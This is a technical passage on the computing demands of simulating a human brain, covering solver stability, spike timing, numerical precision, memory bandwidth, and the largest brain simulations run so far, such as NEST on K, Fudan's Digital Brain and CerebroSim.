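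The Hodgkin-Huxley equations are nonlinear and stiff. A system is stiff when a solver has to take much shorter steps than the smoothness of the solution would suggest, a definition discussed in *Automatically Selecting a Suitable Integration Scheme for Systems of Differential Equations*. The fastest process in the model limits the step size. If a voltage decays to zero with time constant τ, forward Euler multiplies it by 1 − Δt/τ at every step, so once Δt exceeds 2τ, the computed voltage changes sign and grows at each step. With Tian and Zhou's constants, the leak alone gives the membrane a time constant of about 3 milliseconds, but this drops to about 0.03 milliseconds if a quarter of the sodium conductance opens during a spike.

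Implicit methods avoid this instability by using the rate of change at the end of the step. The backward Euler method multiplies the decaying voltage at each step by 1/(1 + Δt/τ), which lies between 0 and 1 for any step length. However, the new value appears on both sides of the equation, so the program has to solve for it. A stable answer may also be inaccurate.

Tian and Zhou use an exponential method, which solves the fast linear part of the equations exactly and approximates the rest, only for the 3.5 milliseconds after a neuron crosses its threshold. Otherwise they use an ordinary second-order method, whose error falls fourfold when the step halves. In a network of 100 neurons, this combination with steps of up to 0.277 milliseconds matched the accuracy of the ordinary method at 0.01 milliseconds and was more than ten times as efficient. Using the exponential method all the time with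 the longer step made the program miss spikes.

Evaluating the equations twice per step takes roughly 23,000 operations per millisecond for the ordinary method with 0.01-millisecond steps, and about 800 with the longest of Tian and Zhou's steps, ignoring the extra exponentials in their method. Izhikevich's figure of 1,200 is therefore reasonable for a good solver, but too low for a simple one if high accuracy matters.

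Current flows between neighbouring compartments of a branched neuron, so an implicit step gives one equation per compartment, and the program has to solve them all together. Standard elimination on 10,000 equations takes nearly 10^12 operations. Michael Hines devised a method that uses the tree structure of a neuron's branches. The program starts at the tips and eliminates each compartment's voltage from its parent's equation until the root's equation has only one unknown. It then works back outward, solving for the other voltages. *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* (2019) lists this linear-time representation alongside staggered updating, in which voltages and gates are updated half a step apart so that each update can use known values of the other.

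Hines's method takes about eight operations per compartment, or 80,000 for the whole neuron. The channels in each compartment take far more, about 115 operations, which is why the level 5 totals can be estimated by multiplying the operations per compartment by the number of compartments.

### What a longer step does to spike times

Halving the time step doubles the number of updates, so modellers want the longest step they can safely use. The step must be short enough to keep the simulation stable, and how short depends on the channel model. *Simulations of Complex and Microscopic Models of Cardiac Electrophysiology* describes a heart cell simulation in which channels that moved between several distinct states required steps of 0.0001 milliseconds, a thousand times shorter than usual. Simple neuron models that are solved exactly don't have this stability limit, but their step still can't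 exceed the shortest delay between a spike and its effect on another neuron. Otherwise the result would depend on the order in which the program updated the neurons.

Spike timing is a further constraint because a basic clock-driven simulation can produce a spike only at the end of a step. The neuron in the earlier example should fire at 6.93 milliseconds, but an exact solver with steps of 0.1 milliseconds would record the spike at 7.0. Under constant input, each new cycle starts from the late reset and adds another 0.07 milliseconds of delay, so the neuron is about 7 milliseconds behind after 100 spikes.

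Morrison and colleagues cite earlier work showing that confining spikes to the time grid can seriously distort synchrony in some networks. Shortening the step is an inefficient remedy, since halving it doubles the number of steps but only halves the error. A better method is to estimate when the voltage crossed the threshold within the step, for example by linear interpolation between the two computed values, and send that time with the spike. In Tian and Zhou's network, leaving out this correction reduced a second-order method to first-order accuracy. Morrison and colleagues found that for a wide range of input rates, simulations with exact spike times were more accurate than those that confined spikes to the grid, and also faster because they could use longer steps.

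### Updating by the clock or by the spike

A clock-driven program that updates 10^14 synapses every 0.1 milliseconds performs 10^18 synapse updates per second. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, so if each synapse receives one spike per second, it performs 10^14. At ten operations per update, the clock-driven program requires 10^19 FLOP/s and the event-driven program 10^15. Linear synapses need only one addition per update, which reduces the event-driven requirement to 10^14 FLOP/s.

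Event-driven updating saves much less computation for neurons than for synapses. Morrison and colleagues point out that a neuron with 10,000 synapses, each active once a second, receives a spike every 0.1 milliseconds on average. Updating the neuron at every arrival takes as many updates as using a fixed 0.1-millisecond time step, and the program also has to keep the arrivals in order. Event-driven updating of neurons also needs a formula for the voltage at any later time, which the Hodgkin-Huxley equations don't have. It therefore makes sense to update neurons at fixed time steps and synapses only when spikes arrive. In the human example, 86 billion neurons at ten operations per 0.1-millisecond step would take about 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so the neurons would need more arithmetic than the synapses.

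The saving on synapses equals the number of steps per second divided by the mean firing rate. At 10,000 steps per second, it falls to 2,000-fold at 5 Hz and 100-fold in a circuit firing at 100 Hz. Some connections also act continuously, such as gap junctions, which are direct electrical contacts that carry current whenever the two neurons differ in voltage. If one connection in a hundred needed updating at every step, those 10^12 connections would take 10^16 updates per second, a hundred times as many as all the others together.

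Learning also reduces the saving, by an amount that depends on the learning rule. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse changes according to the timing of spikes on its two sides, and the program keeps a trace of recent spikes that fades with time. Recomputing every trace at every step would again require the 10^18 updates. But if the trace fades exponentially, the program can wait until the next spike and apply all the missed decay in one multiplication. The program also has to update a synapse when the receiving neuron fires, which roughly doubles the number of events to 2 × 10^14 per second. A rule that depends on a continuously changing voltage or chemical concentration can't skip steps this way unless a formula gives the solution of its equations between spikes.

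### Number formats and rounding

Scientific computing usually uses 64-bit floating-point numbers, which carry about 16 significant decimal digits. The 32-bit version carries about seven and the 16-bit version about three. Fixed-point formats use evenly spaced values. One common 32-bit fixed-point format has a spacing of 0.00003 and a range of about ±65,000.

Shorter and simpler number formats reduce the energy, chip area and memory a simulation needs. *Stochastic rounding and reduced-precision fixed-point arithmetic for solving neural ordinary differential equations* (Hopkins, Mikaitis and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that adding two 32-bit integers takes a ninth of the energy and a thirtieth of the chip area of adding two 32-bit floating-point numbers. Halving the length of a number also halves the memory it occupies and the data the machine has to move. These memory and data savings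 may matter more than the savings in arithmetic, since Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the links between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks for mammalian-scale simulations.

Hopkins and colleagues tested how much numerical precision a simulated neuron needs. They simulated two types of Izhikevich neuron, each receiving a constant current, in time steps of 0.1 milliseconds on SpiNNaker, a computer made of many small low-energy processors. They compared the time of the 650th spike with its time when the same method used 64-bit arithmetic. That spike came after 69 seconds in one type of neuron and 165 seconds in the other. The table gives the range of absolute errors across both types and several solvers.

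| Format | Rounding | Error at the 650th spike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit floating point | nearest | 3–30 ms |
| 32-bit fixed point | down | 10–356 ms |
| 32-bit fixed point | nearest | 2–68 ms |
| 32-bit fixed point | stochastic | 1–4 ms (average of 100 runs) |
| 16-bit fixed point | down | 2.4–23 seconds |
| 16-bit fixed point | nearest | 0.7–0.9 seconds, or no spikes at all |
| 16-bit fixed point | stochastic | 0.4–0.9 seconds |

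Stochastic rounding chooses at random between the two nearest values, with odds that make the average correct. If only whole numbers were available, 2.3 would round to 2 with probability 0.7 and to 3 with probability 0.3. This matters most for very small changes, because rounding to the nearest value discards any change smaller than half the gap between adjacent values, however often it recurs. In the 16-bit runs, this prevented one type of neuron from ever firing. With stochastic rounding, some of these changes do alter the stored value.

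Replacing ordinary rounding with stochastic rounding made the solver about 30 percent slower, mostly because it had to generate random numbers. Six random bits per rounding were enough. Mikaitis (2020), in *Stochastic Rounding*, describes a circuit that would perform stochastic rounding in hardware on the next SpiNNaker chip.

Fernandez-Hart, Knight and Kalganova simulated all 20 of Izhikevich's firing patterns for one second in *Posit and floating-point based Izhikevich neuron* (2024). For 19 of them, 32-bit floating point gave the same result as 64-bit. This is compatible with the errors of up to 30 milliseconds on SpiNNaker, which took more than a minute to build up. At 16 bits the results diverged. Posits, which devote more of their bits to precision for numbers of moderate size, reduced the timing error in regular spiking 18-fold compared with 16-bit floating point. Rescaling the equations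 to make voltages a hundred times smaller removed the error in that pattern, so the error depended on the choice of units as well as the format.

### Is error smaller than the brain's noise harmless?

Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for emulation tolerates model errors that are smaller than the brain's own noise. The SpiNNaker results confirm that such errors can still matter if they all point in the same direction. In the 32-bit fixed-point runs, the gap between representable values was 0.00003, far smaller than any plausible fluctuation in membrane voltage. Always rounding down still made the 650th spike up to 356 milliseconds early in 69 seconds, which amounts to a firing rate half a percent too high. In 16-bit arithmetic, with a gap of 0.008, the same neuron fired nearly 50% too fast. The errors from stochastic rounding largely cancelled out.

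Constants can cause the same kind of drift. Hopkins and colleagues found that their compiler was cutting off decimals instead of rounding them. In the 32-bit fixed-point format this turns the 0.04 in Izhikevich's equation into 0.03998. At −65 millivolts the difference slows the voltage's rise by about 0.09 millivolts per millisecond, as much as a two percent cut in the experiment's input current. (The errors in the table are what remained after they had corrected the constants.)

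A steady current is a severe test, though, because nothing interrupts the drift. When Hopkins and colleagues used an input that faded like the current from a synapse, the 32-bit formats all gave almost perfect spike times. Adding a tiny random fluctuation to the steady current improved the 32-bit floating-point results in every case and many of the fixed-point ones, but one combination of solver and neuron still had large errors with rounding to the nearest value, whatever the noise level. The brain's noise might also reduce errors in a simulation, if the model includes it.

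32-bit arithmetic is probably accurate enough for voltages if the rounding has no consistent direction, and 16-bit arithmetic may be enough with carefully scaled equations. Synaptic strengths need more care, because learning often changes them by less than the gap between neighbouring values. Ordinary rounding would discard these changes, and the emulation would fail to learn from experiences that altered the original brain. Artificial neural networks have the same problem. Hopkins and colleagues describe a study in which training began to fail below 12 bits, but worked with as few as 4 when the program rounded up or down at random (stochastic rounding). Intel's Loihi chip already uses stochastic rounding for its seven-bit learning traces.

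## Memory capacity, memory bandwidth and the delivery of spikes

A computer with enough FLOP/s for a brain model can still run it far too slowly. In *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers*, Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues (2014) used the simulator NEST to fill the memory of Japan's K computer with a network of 1.86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses. Each neuron needed about ten operations per time step. If each synaptic event also needed ten, one second of activity required roughly 7 × 10^14 operations. K could have done these in 0.06 seconds at its peak speed, but the run took 2,482 seconds.

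The rest of the time went mostly to finding and moving data. This depends on memory capacity, bandwidth and latency, which is the delay between requesting data and receiving it. Latency slows a program most when it makes many small requests in an unpredictable order, as it does when delivering spikes.

### The path of one spike

NEST distributes neurons evenly among a supercomputer's nodes, which are separate computers joined by a network. It stores each synapse on the node that holds the receiving neuron. In the version described in *Extremely Scalable Spiking Neuronal Network Simulation Code* (Jordan, Ippen et al., 2018), a spike passes through six stages.

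The first is detection, in which a processor core updates its neurons in steps of 0.1 milliseconds and checks whether any voltage has crossed the threshold. The core works through the neurons in order, so the hardware can fetch the next neuron's data in advance. Latency therefore matters little, and arithmetic and bandwidth limit the speed. The core can also advance a neuron by several steps at a time, because no spike takes effect until the shortest synaptic delay in the network has passed. In these tests that delay was 1.5 milliseconds, or 15 steps.

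In the next step, packing, the core reads the firing neuron's list of targets and copies the entries into buffers sorted by destination. Each entry takes eight bytes and gives the location of one synapse, so a neuron with 10,000 targets has an 80-kilobyte list. Reading the list in sequence uses bandwidth efficiently. The list mainly strains capacity, because it occupies memory all the time, while a neuron firing at 1 Hz needs it only once a second. Jordan and colleagues suggest keeping each list compressed until its neuron fires.

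At the end of each 1.5-millisecond interval, all the nodes exchange their buffers. The messages are small and every node has to wait for the slowest, so latency usually limits the speed. When Jordan and colleagues spread a network of about 1.15 million neurons over more and more nodes, the run time stopped falling at 8,192 nodes. Simulating one second of activity then took 16 seconds, and communication was the main obstacle to going faster.

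Network bandwidth could also become a problem at human scale. If 10^14 synapses were spread at random over the 20,000 graphics processors in Schons's estimate, nearly every synaptic event would need its own entry in a message. At eight bytes per entry and a mean firing rate of 1 Hz, each processor would receive about 40 gigabytes per second of brain time. About half of a cortical neuron's inputs come from nearby neurons, so keeping neighbours on the same processor would remove much of this traffic. But neighbouring neurons also tend to be active together, which could overload some processors while others are idle.

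The fourth stage is lookup, in which the receiving node finds the synapse. In the 2018 version, the message contains the synapse's position, so this is quick. In the 2014 version, every node received every spike, and each core checked a table to see whether it held any of that neuron's targets. On K, more than 99 percent of these checks found none. Each core checked about 8.4 billion spikes per simulated second, and the run time of 2,482 seconds allows 0.3 microseconds per check, about as long as a few accesses to main memory. The checks alone could explain most of the run time. Sending spikes only to the nodes that needed them cut the run time by more than 55 percent on all 28,672 nodes of JUQUEEN, a German supercomputer.

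The core then reads the synapse's record from memory. Processors typically fetch memory in 64-byte blocks, so reading a 24-byte record wastes more than half the bandwidth it uses, and the next record is probably stored elsewhere. Both latency and bandwidth limit this stage. Kunkel and colleagues found that the same network ran faster with smaller records, even though the arithmetic was unchanged. Jordan and colleagues found that a simulation on a laptop took 75 percent longer if the program did not group synapses by sending neuron. Some of that increase came from extra messages and some from less orderly memory access.

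Finally, the core adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's circular buffer. The buffer has one slot for each coming time step, and the strength goes into the slot for the step when the spike takes effect. This requires another scattered memory access, again limited by latency and bandwidth.

### How many bytes a synapse needs

In the 2014 version of NEST, a synapse with a fixed strength takes 16 bytes. The address of the receiving neuron takes two, which is enough because it only has to distinguish the neurons on one core. The delay and type of synapse together take four, the strength takes eight, and the other two are padding that keeps the record aligned in memory. A synapse that learns from spike timing needs another eight bytes for its trace of recent spikes, making 24.

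The roadmap's eight bytes per synapse leave no room for a separate delay. NEST could match that total by storing the strength in two bytes instead of eight, but only for synapses whose strengths never change. Dasbach, Tetzlaff and colleagues (2021) report in *Dynamical Characteristics of Recurrent Neuronal Networks Are Robust Against Low Synaptic Weight Resolution* that networks keep their general pattern of activity when strengths are stored less precisely. An emulation would also have to preserve the memories those strengths encode, which is a stricter requirement.

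A simulator also needs memory for finding the right synapses when a neuron fires. The K simulation used 1.07 petabytes, or 96 bytes per synapse. Based on the sizes Kunkel and colleagues list, the synapse records take up about 21 of those bytes on average and the containers holding them take up 24. The tables that each core used to check incoming spikes take up another 37. Each table needs a third of a byte for every neuron in the network, and each of K's more than 660,000 cores stored its own copy. Message buffers, system software and inefficient allocation probably account for the rest.

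Earlier versions needed even more memory. A 2012 paper by Kunkel and colleagues introduced these compact tables, which save space when a core holds none of a neuron's targets. In *Supercomputers Ready for Use as Discovery Machines for Neuroscience*, Helias, Kunkel and colleagues (2012) used a mathematical model of memory use to fit 10^8 neurons and 10^12 synapses on K. But each synapse record still took 48 bytes, plus at least 96 more if it was the neuron's only synapse on that core, which is nearly always the case on a machine as large as K.

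The 2018 version replaces the tables with target lists on the sending side, so the memory needed per node no longer grows with the size of the network. JUQUEEN's 448 terabytes could hold about 8.2 trillion synapses, at no more than 55 bytes each.

In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) fitted 3.8 billion synapses into the 64 gigabytes of memory on one graphics processor, or at most about 17 bytes per synapse. The synapses had fixed strengths, and some of the data for locating them can be kept in the host computer's memory.

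| Model | What the figure includes | Bytes per synapse | Petabytes for 10^14 synapses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roadmap, level 4 | address and state | 8 | 0.8 |
| NEST, 2014 | record of a fixed synapse | 16 | 1.6 |
| NEST, 2014 | record of a learning synapse | 24 | 2.4 |
| NEST on K, 2014 | all memory used | 96 | 9.6 |
| NEST on JUQUEEN, 2018 | all memory in the machine | 55 | 5.5 |
| NEST GPU, 2025 | all memory on the graphics processor, no learning | 17 | 1.7 |

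El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of memory, so it could hold 10^14 learning synapses if the program stored them efficiently. A brain with 10^15 synapses would need ten times as much memory as one with 10^14, and its synapse records alone would take 24 petabytes.

### Moving the data for a human brain

Each of El Capitan's processors has 128 gigabytes of fast memory and can read it at up to 5.3 terabytes per second. The whole machine's memory bandwidth is about 2.2 × 10^17 bytes per second.

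A clock-driven program that read 10^14 records of 24 bytes every 0.1 milliseconds would need a memory bandwidth of 2.4 × 10^19 bytes per second. Moving that much data in real time would take about 110 El Capitans, although six could do the arithmetic at ten operations per update. Each of El Capitan's processors needs 24 milliseconds to read its full memory once, so a program that does this at every 0.1-millisecond step runs at least 240 times slower than real time, whatever the size of the brain.

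Event-driven updating greatly reduces memory traffic. At an average firing rate of 1 Hz, a human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. Delivering a spike to a learning synapse requires fetching and writing back two 64-byte blocks, one for the synapse and one for the receiving neuron's buffer. This moves 256 bytes per event, or 2.6 × 10^16 to 2.6 × 10^17 bytes per second. Only about 48 of the 256 bytes are useful, so organising the data better could cut the traffic to around a fifth.

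Neurons add less memory traffic. Reading and writing three four-byte numbers for each of 86 billion neurons, 10,000 times a second, takes 2 × 10^16 bytes per second of bandwidth. Advancing each neuron 15 steps at a time reduces this to about 1.4 × 10^15 bytes per second.

El Capitan's peak memory bandwidth is therefore enough for 10^14 synapses at 1 Hz but slightly too low for 10^15. A mean rate of 5 Hz would multiply the synaptic traffic by five, and programs with scattered memory access fall well short of peak bandwidth. Even at the peak, El Capitan can perform about eight operations for every byte it reads. A synaptic event uses perhaps ten operations for 256 bytes, so the machine's arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 percent of the time.

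Simulations of more detailed neurons can still be limited by memory bandwidth and network latency rather than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Cremonesi and colleagues, which found that both were key bottlenecks for every type of neuron model studied, from point neurons with simple synaptic currents to neurons with many compartments and voltage-dependent synaptic currents. The bottlenecks were worst with many neurons and many inputs per neuron.

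A rough count for one Hodgkin-Huxley compartment gives a similar result. With four variables and ten parameters at four bytes each, an update reads 56 bytes and writes 16. It performs about 115 operations, or 1.6 per byte, well below El Capitan's eight. This ratio would rise if the processor could keep a neuron's data in its small, fast on-chip memory for several steps.

Zanichelli and colleagues also cite the 2014 NEST paper as identifying network bandwidth as a key bottleneck. In that paper, Kunkel and colleagues emphasize memory more. They say that storing synapses limits the number of neurons per core, and that most operations involve random memory access.

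### The memory wall

Processors have outpaced memory for decades, a trend engineers call the memory wall. According to figures quoted by Zanichelli and colleagues, peak FLOP/s have grown about threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of connections between processors 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, these rates compound to increases of about 59,000-fold in peak FLOP/s, 110-fold in memory bandwidth and 29-fold in connection bandwidth.

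Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than computing speed. Japan's Earth Simulator had 41 teraFLOP/s and 10 terabytes of memory in 2004. El Capitan has about 42,400 times the computing speed but only 540 times the memory. The Earth Simulator could do about four operations per second for each byte of memory, while El Capitan can do about 320.

At these growth rates, a tenfold improvement takes about four years for arithmetic and ten for memory bandwidth, so forecasts based on FLOP/s alone are likely to be too optimistic about when a machine could run a brain model at a given speed. Adding processors increases both arithmetic capacity and bandwidth, but it also spreads the model over more machines and increases the communication between them.

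### Building larger networks and waiting less

Before a simulation can start, the computer has to set up every synapse in memory. Golosio and colleagues had each graphics processor build its own part of a random network without exchanging messages. The sending and receiving processors started their random number generators from the same seed, so both generated the same list of connected neurons. The method worked on 1,024 processors with 2.59 trillion synapses. For a model of macaque visual cortex, building the network directly on the graphics processors cut construction time from 686 seconds to 56 seconds.

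Memory capacity remained the main constraint. Moving some lookup data to the host computer's memory left room for larger networks but slowed construction and simulation. Golosio and colleagues predict that the European supercomputer JUPITER could hold 10^14 synapses, extrapolating from tests in which a few processors each built their share of a much larger network.

An emulation could not use the shared-seed method, because its connections would come from a scan. The program would have to load them from files and give each sending processor the locations of its targets. Golosio and colleagues leave efficient loading of complete connectomes to future work.

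Processors can lose a lot of time waiting for each other during a simulation. *OACM* (Feng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reduces this waiting by letting processors continue for several steps before they synchronise. If a spike arrives too late, the program returns the affected neuron to an earlier saved state and recalculates its activity from there. If the neuron has already sent a spike wrongly, the program sends an "anti-spike" to cancel it.

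On up to 174 nodes, this program simulated a model of the marmoset brain up to 1.4 times faster than CORTEX, the simulator it builds on, and more than 22 times faster than NEST. CORTEX already communicates and computes at the same time, so there is less waiting to remove. The saved states include each neuron's voltage and input but not its synaptic strengths. If synaptic strengths could change during the simulation, the program would also have to undo any changes caused by mistaken spikes, which would take more memory and data movement.

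### Regenerating synapses instead of storing them

Procedural connectivity avoids storing most synapses. *Larger GPU-accelerated brain simulations with procedural connectivity* (Knight and Nowotny, 2021) describes the method, and Golosio and colleagues note that it allows a single graphics processor to simulate millions of neurons. A pseudo-random number generator always produces the same sequence from the same seed, so whenever a neuron fires, the program can use that neuron's seed to regenerate its targets, strengths and delays, deliver the spike, and discard the list. This takes less memory but more arithmetic, for which modern processors have abundant capacity. The program still has to write to every target neuron.

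The method works because the modeller will accept any network that follows certain statistical rules, whereas an emulation needs one particular network. Specifying which 10,000 of 86 billion neurons a given neuron connects to takes at least 25 bits per synapse, if all combinations are equally likely. A seed that reproduced one person's wiring would therefore have to contain about as much information as the list of connections it replaced, and reproducing the synaptic strengths would take more.

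Real wiring isn't completely random, so knowing its rules would reduce the storage needed. If half of a neuron's 10,000 targets were among its million nearest neighbours, the average would fall from 25 bits per synapse to about 17. The program would still have to store whatever the rules could not predict.

The human genome contains the rules for building a brain in less than a gigabyte, but those rules don't specify a particular person's brain, which also depends on chance events during development and a lifetime of learning. Learning is a problem for procedural connectivity even in a network that starts out random, because the program has to store every connection strength that has changed since.

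An emulation could still regenerate details that follow from other stored data. For instance, it might calculate each synapse's delay from the length of the axon instead of storing it. It could also generate whole regions at random if their exact wiring turned out not to matter, but nobody has shown this for any region of the human brain.

For now, procedural connectivity is more useful for testing hardware with brain-sized networks before anyone has a human connectome. The memory used in these tests is weak evidence of how much an emulation would need, as is the memory used by Fudan University's Digital Brain, which reached 10^10 neurons without storing information about individual synapses.

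## The largest brain simulations run so far

At least five runs have simulated networks with about as many neurons as a human brain or cerebellum. The table compares four of them with a smaller, well-known run on the K computer.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Source of the wiring | Machine | Slowdown factor | Synapses stored? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | almost 10^15 | spiking neurons | general mammalian anatomy | 27 processors | 4.3 million | almost certainly not |
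| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | integrate-and-fire | random | 82,944 processors | 2,400 | yes |
| Cerebellum on K, 2020 | 68 billion | about 6 trillion | integrate-and-fire | general anatomy of the cerebellum | 82,944 processors | 416 | probably |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | integrate-and-fire | random, guided by one man's MRI scans | 14,012 graphics processors | 65–119 | probably |
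| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | integrate-and-fire | random, guided by MRI scans | 18,432 nodes | not reported | not reported |

### From a small cluster to the K computer

Izhikevich finished his simulation in October 2005. *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, his own account of it, describes a network representing a sheet of cortex 30 centimetres square and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals to the cortex. The network produced alpha and gamma rhythms, which also appear in recordings from real brains. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days.

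At one byte each, 10^15 synapses would fill a petabyte, or 37 terabytes for each of the 27 processors. No small cluster had that much memory in 2005, so the program must have regenerated its connections as needed. *large brain simulations*, a summary of work by Izhikevich, Gally and Edelman, describes the network as a simplified version of an earlier model, with the same anatomy but no learning, and presents the run as a benchmark of the resources a human-sized model needs. At 3 GHz, the processors together ran about 3.5 × 10^17 clock cycles in those 50 days, or 350 per synapse. If each cycle did about one operation, running the model in real time would take a few times 10^17 operations per second, between the event-driven and clock-driven estimates for spiking neurons.

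The K computer run stored its synapses, so it had to be much smaller. RIKEN (2013), the Japanese institute that operated K, announced that simulating one second of activity had taken 40 minutes. The simulated network was a slightly smaller version of the NEST network that Kunkel and colleagues described a year later. RIKEN put it at 1 percent of the brain's network, which is right if a brain has 10^15 synapses, but the figure is 10 percent if a brain has 10^14. The neurons were connected at random, and RIKEN said the simulation was not meant to provide new insight into the brain.

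Later runs on K were faster because their wiring was more local. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) lists a 2019 simulation of a sheet of cortex by Igarashi and colleagues. It had 24.5 trillion synapses, more than twice as many as Kunkel's network, but simulating one second of activity took only 322 seconds on fewer nodes. The probability of a connection depended on the distance between neurons, and the program divided the sheet into tiles, so most spikes only had to reach the same node or a nearby one. Some of the speedup probably came from specialised software instead of a general simulator.

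Yamaura and colleagues used the same tiling method in 2020 to simulate a human-scale cerebellum, which ran 416 times slower than real time according to the survey. The survey also gives an average of 85 synapses per neuron in the cerebellum, so the model's 68 billion neurons would have only about 5.8 trillion synapses. That is roughly half as many as the 2013 network had with 1.73 billion neurons, so neuron count is a poor guide to a simulation's size. K had about 1.3 petabytes of memory, which is ample for storing 5.8 trillion synapses.

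In 2012, IBM's Compass program simulated 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses, or about 250 synapses per neuron. It reproduced 256 million cores of TrueNorth, IBM's brain-inspired chip, on a Blue Gene/Q supercomputer and ran 388 times slower than real time.

### Fudan University's Digital Brain

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a network built from scans of one person, Jianfeng Feng, the paper's corresponding author. The researchers divided his brain into 23,863 voxels, cubes of tissue three millimetres on each side. They assigned neurons to each voxel in proportion to its grey matter, measured by ordinary MRI. Diffusion MRI, which traces bundles of nerve fibres from the movement of water, gave the probability of a connection between any two voxels. The pattern of connections between cortical layers came from studies of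 the cat's visual cortex. The program then chose the individual connections at random.

Neurons in the cortex received an average of 1,000 synapses each, and neurons in the cerebellum 100. Multiplying these averages by the number of neurons in each region gives 23.9 trillion connections, exactly half the published 47.8 trillion synapses. The model has two types of excitatory receptor and two types of inhibitory receptor, so the published total probably counts each connection twice, once for each of its two receptor types.

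Golosio and colleagues write that the Digital Brain does not store individual synapses, but its developers, Lu and colleagues, describe a table on each graphics processor that lists the sending neuron, synapse type and strength for every incoming connection. The machine has 224 terabytes of graphics memory, or about nine bytes per connection, which is tight but feasible for such a table. The full-scale run therefore probably did store its connections.

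The model ran 65 times slower than real time at a mean firing rate of 7 Hz, 79 times slower at 15 Hz and 119 times slower at 30 Hz. Run time grew more slowly than the firing rate because much of the work doesn't depend on spikes. The program updates every neuron at each step, and all the processors have to wait for the slowest. Extrapolating to 1 Hz suggests that the model would still run about 50 times slower than real time. These figures are for steps of one millisecond, ten times longer than in the K computer runs. Over one simulated second, the longer steps caused errors of around 5 percent in the membrane voltages. Lu and colleagues considered this acceptable for comparison with MRI, which took one image every 0.8 seconds.

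Each graphics processor has a peak speed of about 9 teraFLOP/s, but the stage that calculated synaptic currents reached only 0.15 teraFLOP/s, and the stages that added up incoming spikes reached less than 0.005. Arithmetic was therefore not the bottleneck, and Lu and colleagues attribute the low speeds to the scattered memory access that sparse spikes cause. To reduce traffic between processors, they placed strongly connected voxels on the same processor and sent messages between groups of processors through a single bridge. Better placement cut the heaviest traffic between processors by up to half.

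Lu and colleagues also went further than earlier teams in trying to match their model, the Digital Brain, to a real brain's activity. They adjusted the synaptic strengths until the model reproduced the blood-oxygen signal in functional MRI scans of Feng at rest. The average correlation across voxels was 0.93, but this measures how well they fitted the model and doesn't test a prediction. They fitted a network of 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each, then drew the strengths for the larger network from the same distributions. Because such a small network can match the signal, the match is little evidence that the wiring of 86 billion neurons is right.

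In a second experiment, which was a better test, a participant in the scanner rated how pleasant 30 pictures were. Lu and colleagues estimated the input to the primary visual area from the scan, fed it into the model and let the activity spread. The correlation between the model's activity and the scan was 0.98 in the visual area, where they had fitted the input, but averaged only about 0.5 across the brain and 0.35 in the brainstem. Ratings predicted from the model's activity had a correlation of 0.575 with the participant's. Some of that agreement may come from information already in the scan, since the model's input came from the same trials.

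### CerebroSim

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run with about twice as many synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The network has 100 trillion synapses, or about 1,160 per neuron. Like the Digital Brain, it uses grey matter to set the number of neurons in each voxel and diffusion MRI to set the connections between voxels, but it also includes the time a spike takes to arrive. The cortex is divided into 18,432 voxels, the same as the number of nodes in the run, so the developers probably chose that number to suit the machine.

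Each node ran 16 processes (separate copies of the program), for a total of 294,912. An average process sent spikes to about 19,000 others in messages of only 357 bytes. Network links work best with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, and Feng and colleagues estimate that messages this small would use about 4.4 percent of a link's bandwidth. This problem leads to two others inside each node, delivering the spikes and storing the connections. Three techniques address all three problems.

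The program passes messages from process to process along fixed routes. At each stop, it combines messages with the same next destination into larger packets. Spikes have an average delay of 76 time steps, so the program sends those due in the current step first and uses any spare network capacity to send later ones early. The receiving process holds early spikes until they are due, so the result doesn't change. This made the whole application 59 to 262 percent faster than with standard methods that send every spike to every process.

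CerebroSim gives each processor core its own set of receiving neurons, so that two cores delivering spikes at once never try to update the same neuron. Programs usually prevent such collisions with locks, which make one core wait for the other. In CerebroSim, every core reads all the incoming spikes but processes only the synapses on its own neurons. The program also keeps the synapses and their index in the node's fastest memory and fetches the next entries before it needs them.

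In an ordinary connection index, each process stores an entry for every neuron in the network, even neurons with no targets on that process. CerebroSim leaves out the empty entries, which cut memory use to 65 percent of the original. Regenerating the synapses from random seeds instead of storing them cut it to 21.8 percent. Feng and colleagues measured these savings on 144 nodes with 0.78 percent of the brain's regions. At full scale, an index with a four-byte entry for each of 86 billion neurons would take 344 gigabytes per process. Each process has only 36 gigabytes, so the run would have been impossible without compression.

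The full run sustained 24.44 petaFLOP/s (2.444 × 10^16 FLOP/s), about 1.1 percent of the 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s that its 18,432 nodes could in principle reach at their peak speed of 120.6 teraFLOP/s each. This fits the Digital Brain results and the estimates in the previous section, in which processors spend most of their time waiting for data.

Feng and colleagues also report that the whole-brain model needs at least 4,608 nodes. Less computing speed would only slow the simulation, so a minimum number of nodes implies a memory limit. At 576 gigabytes each, 4,608 nodes have 2.65 petabytes of memory. If half as many nodes were too few, the model needs between 1.3 and 2.65 petabytes, or 13 to 27 bytes per synapse. Storing the synapses would take about that much, but the program may not have stored them, because neurons, indexes and message buffers also need memory.

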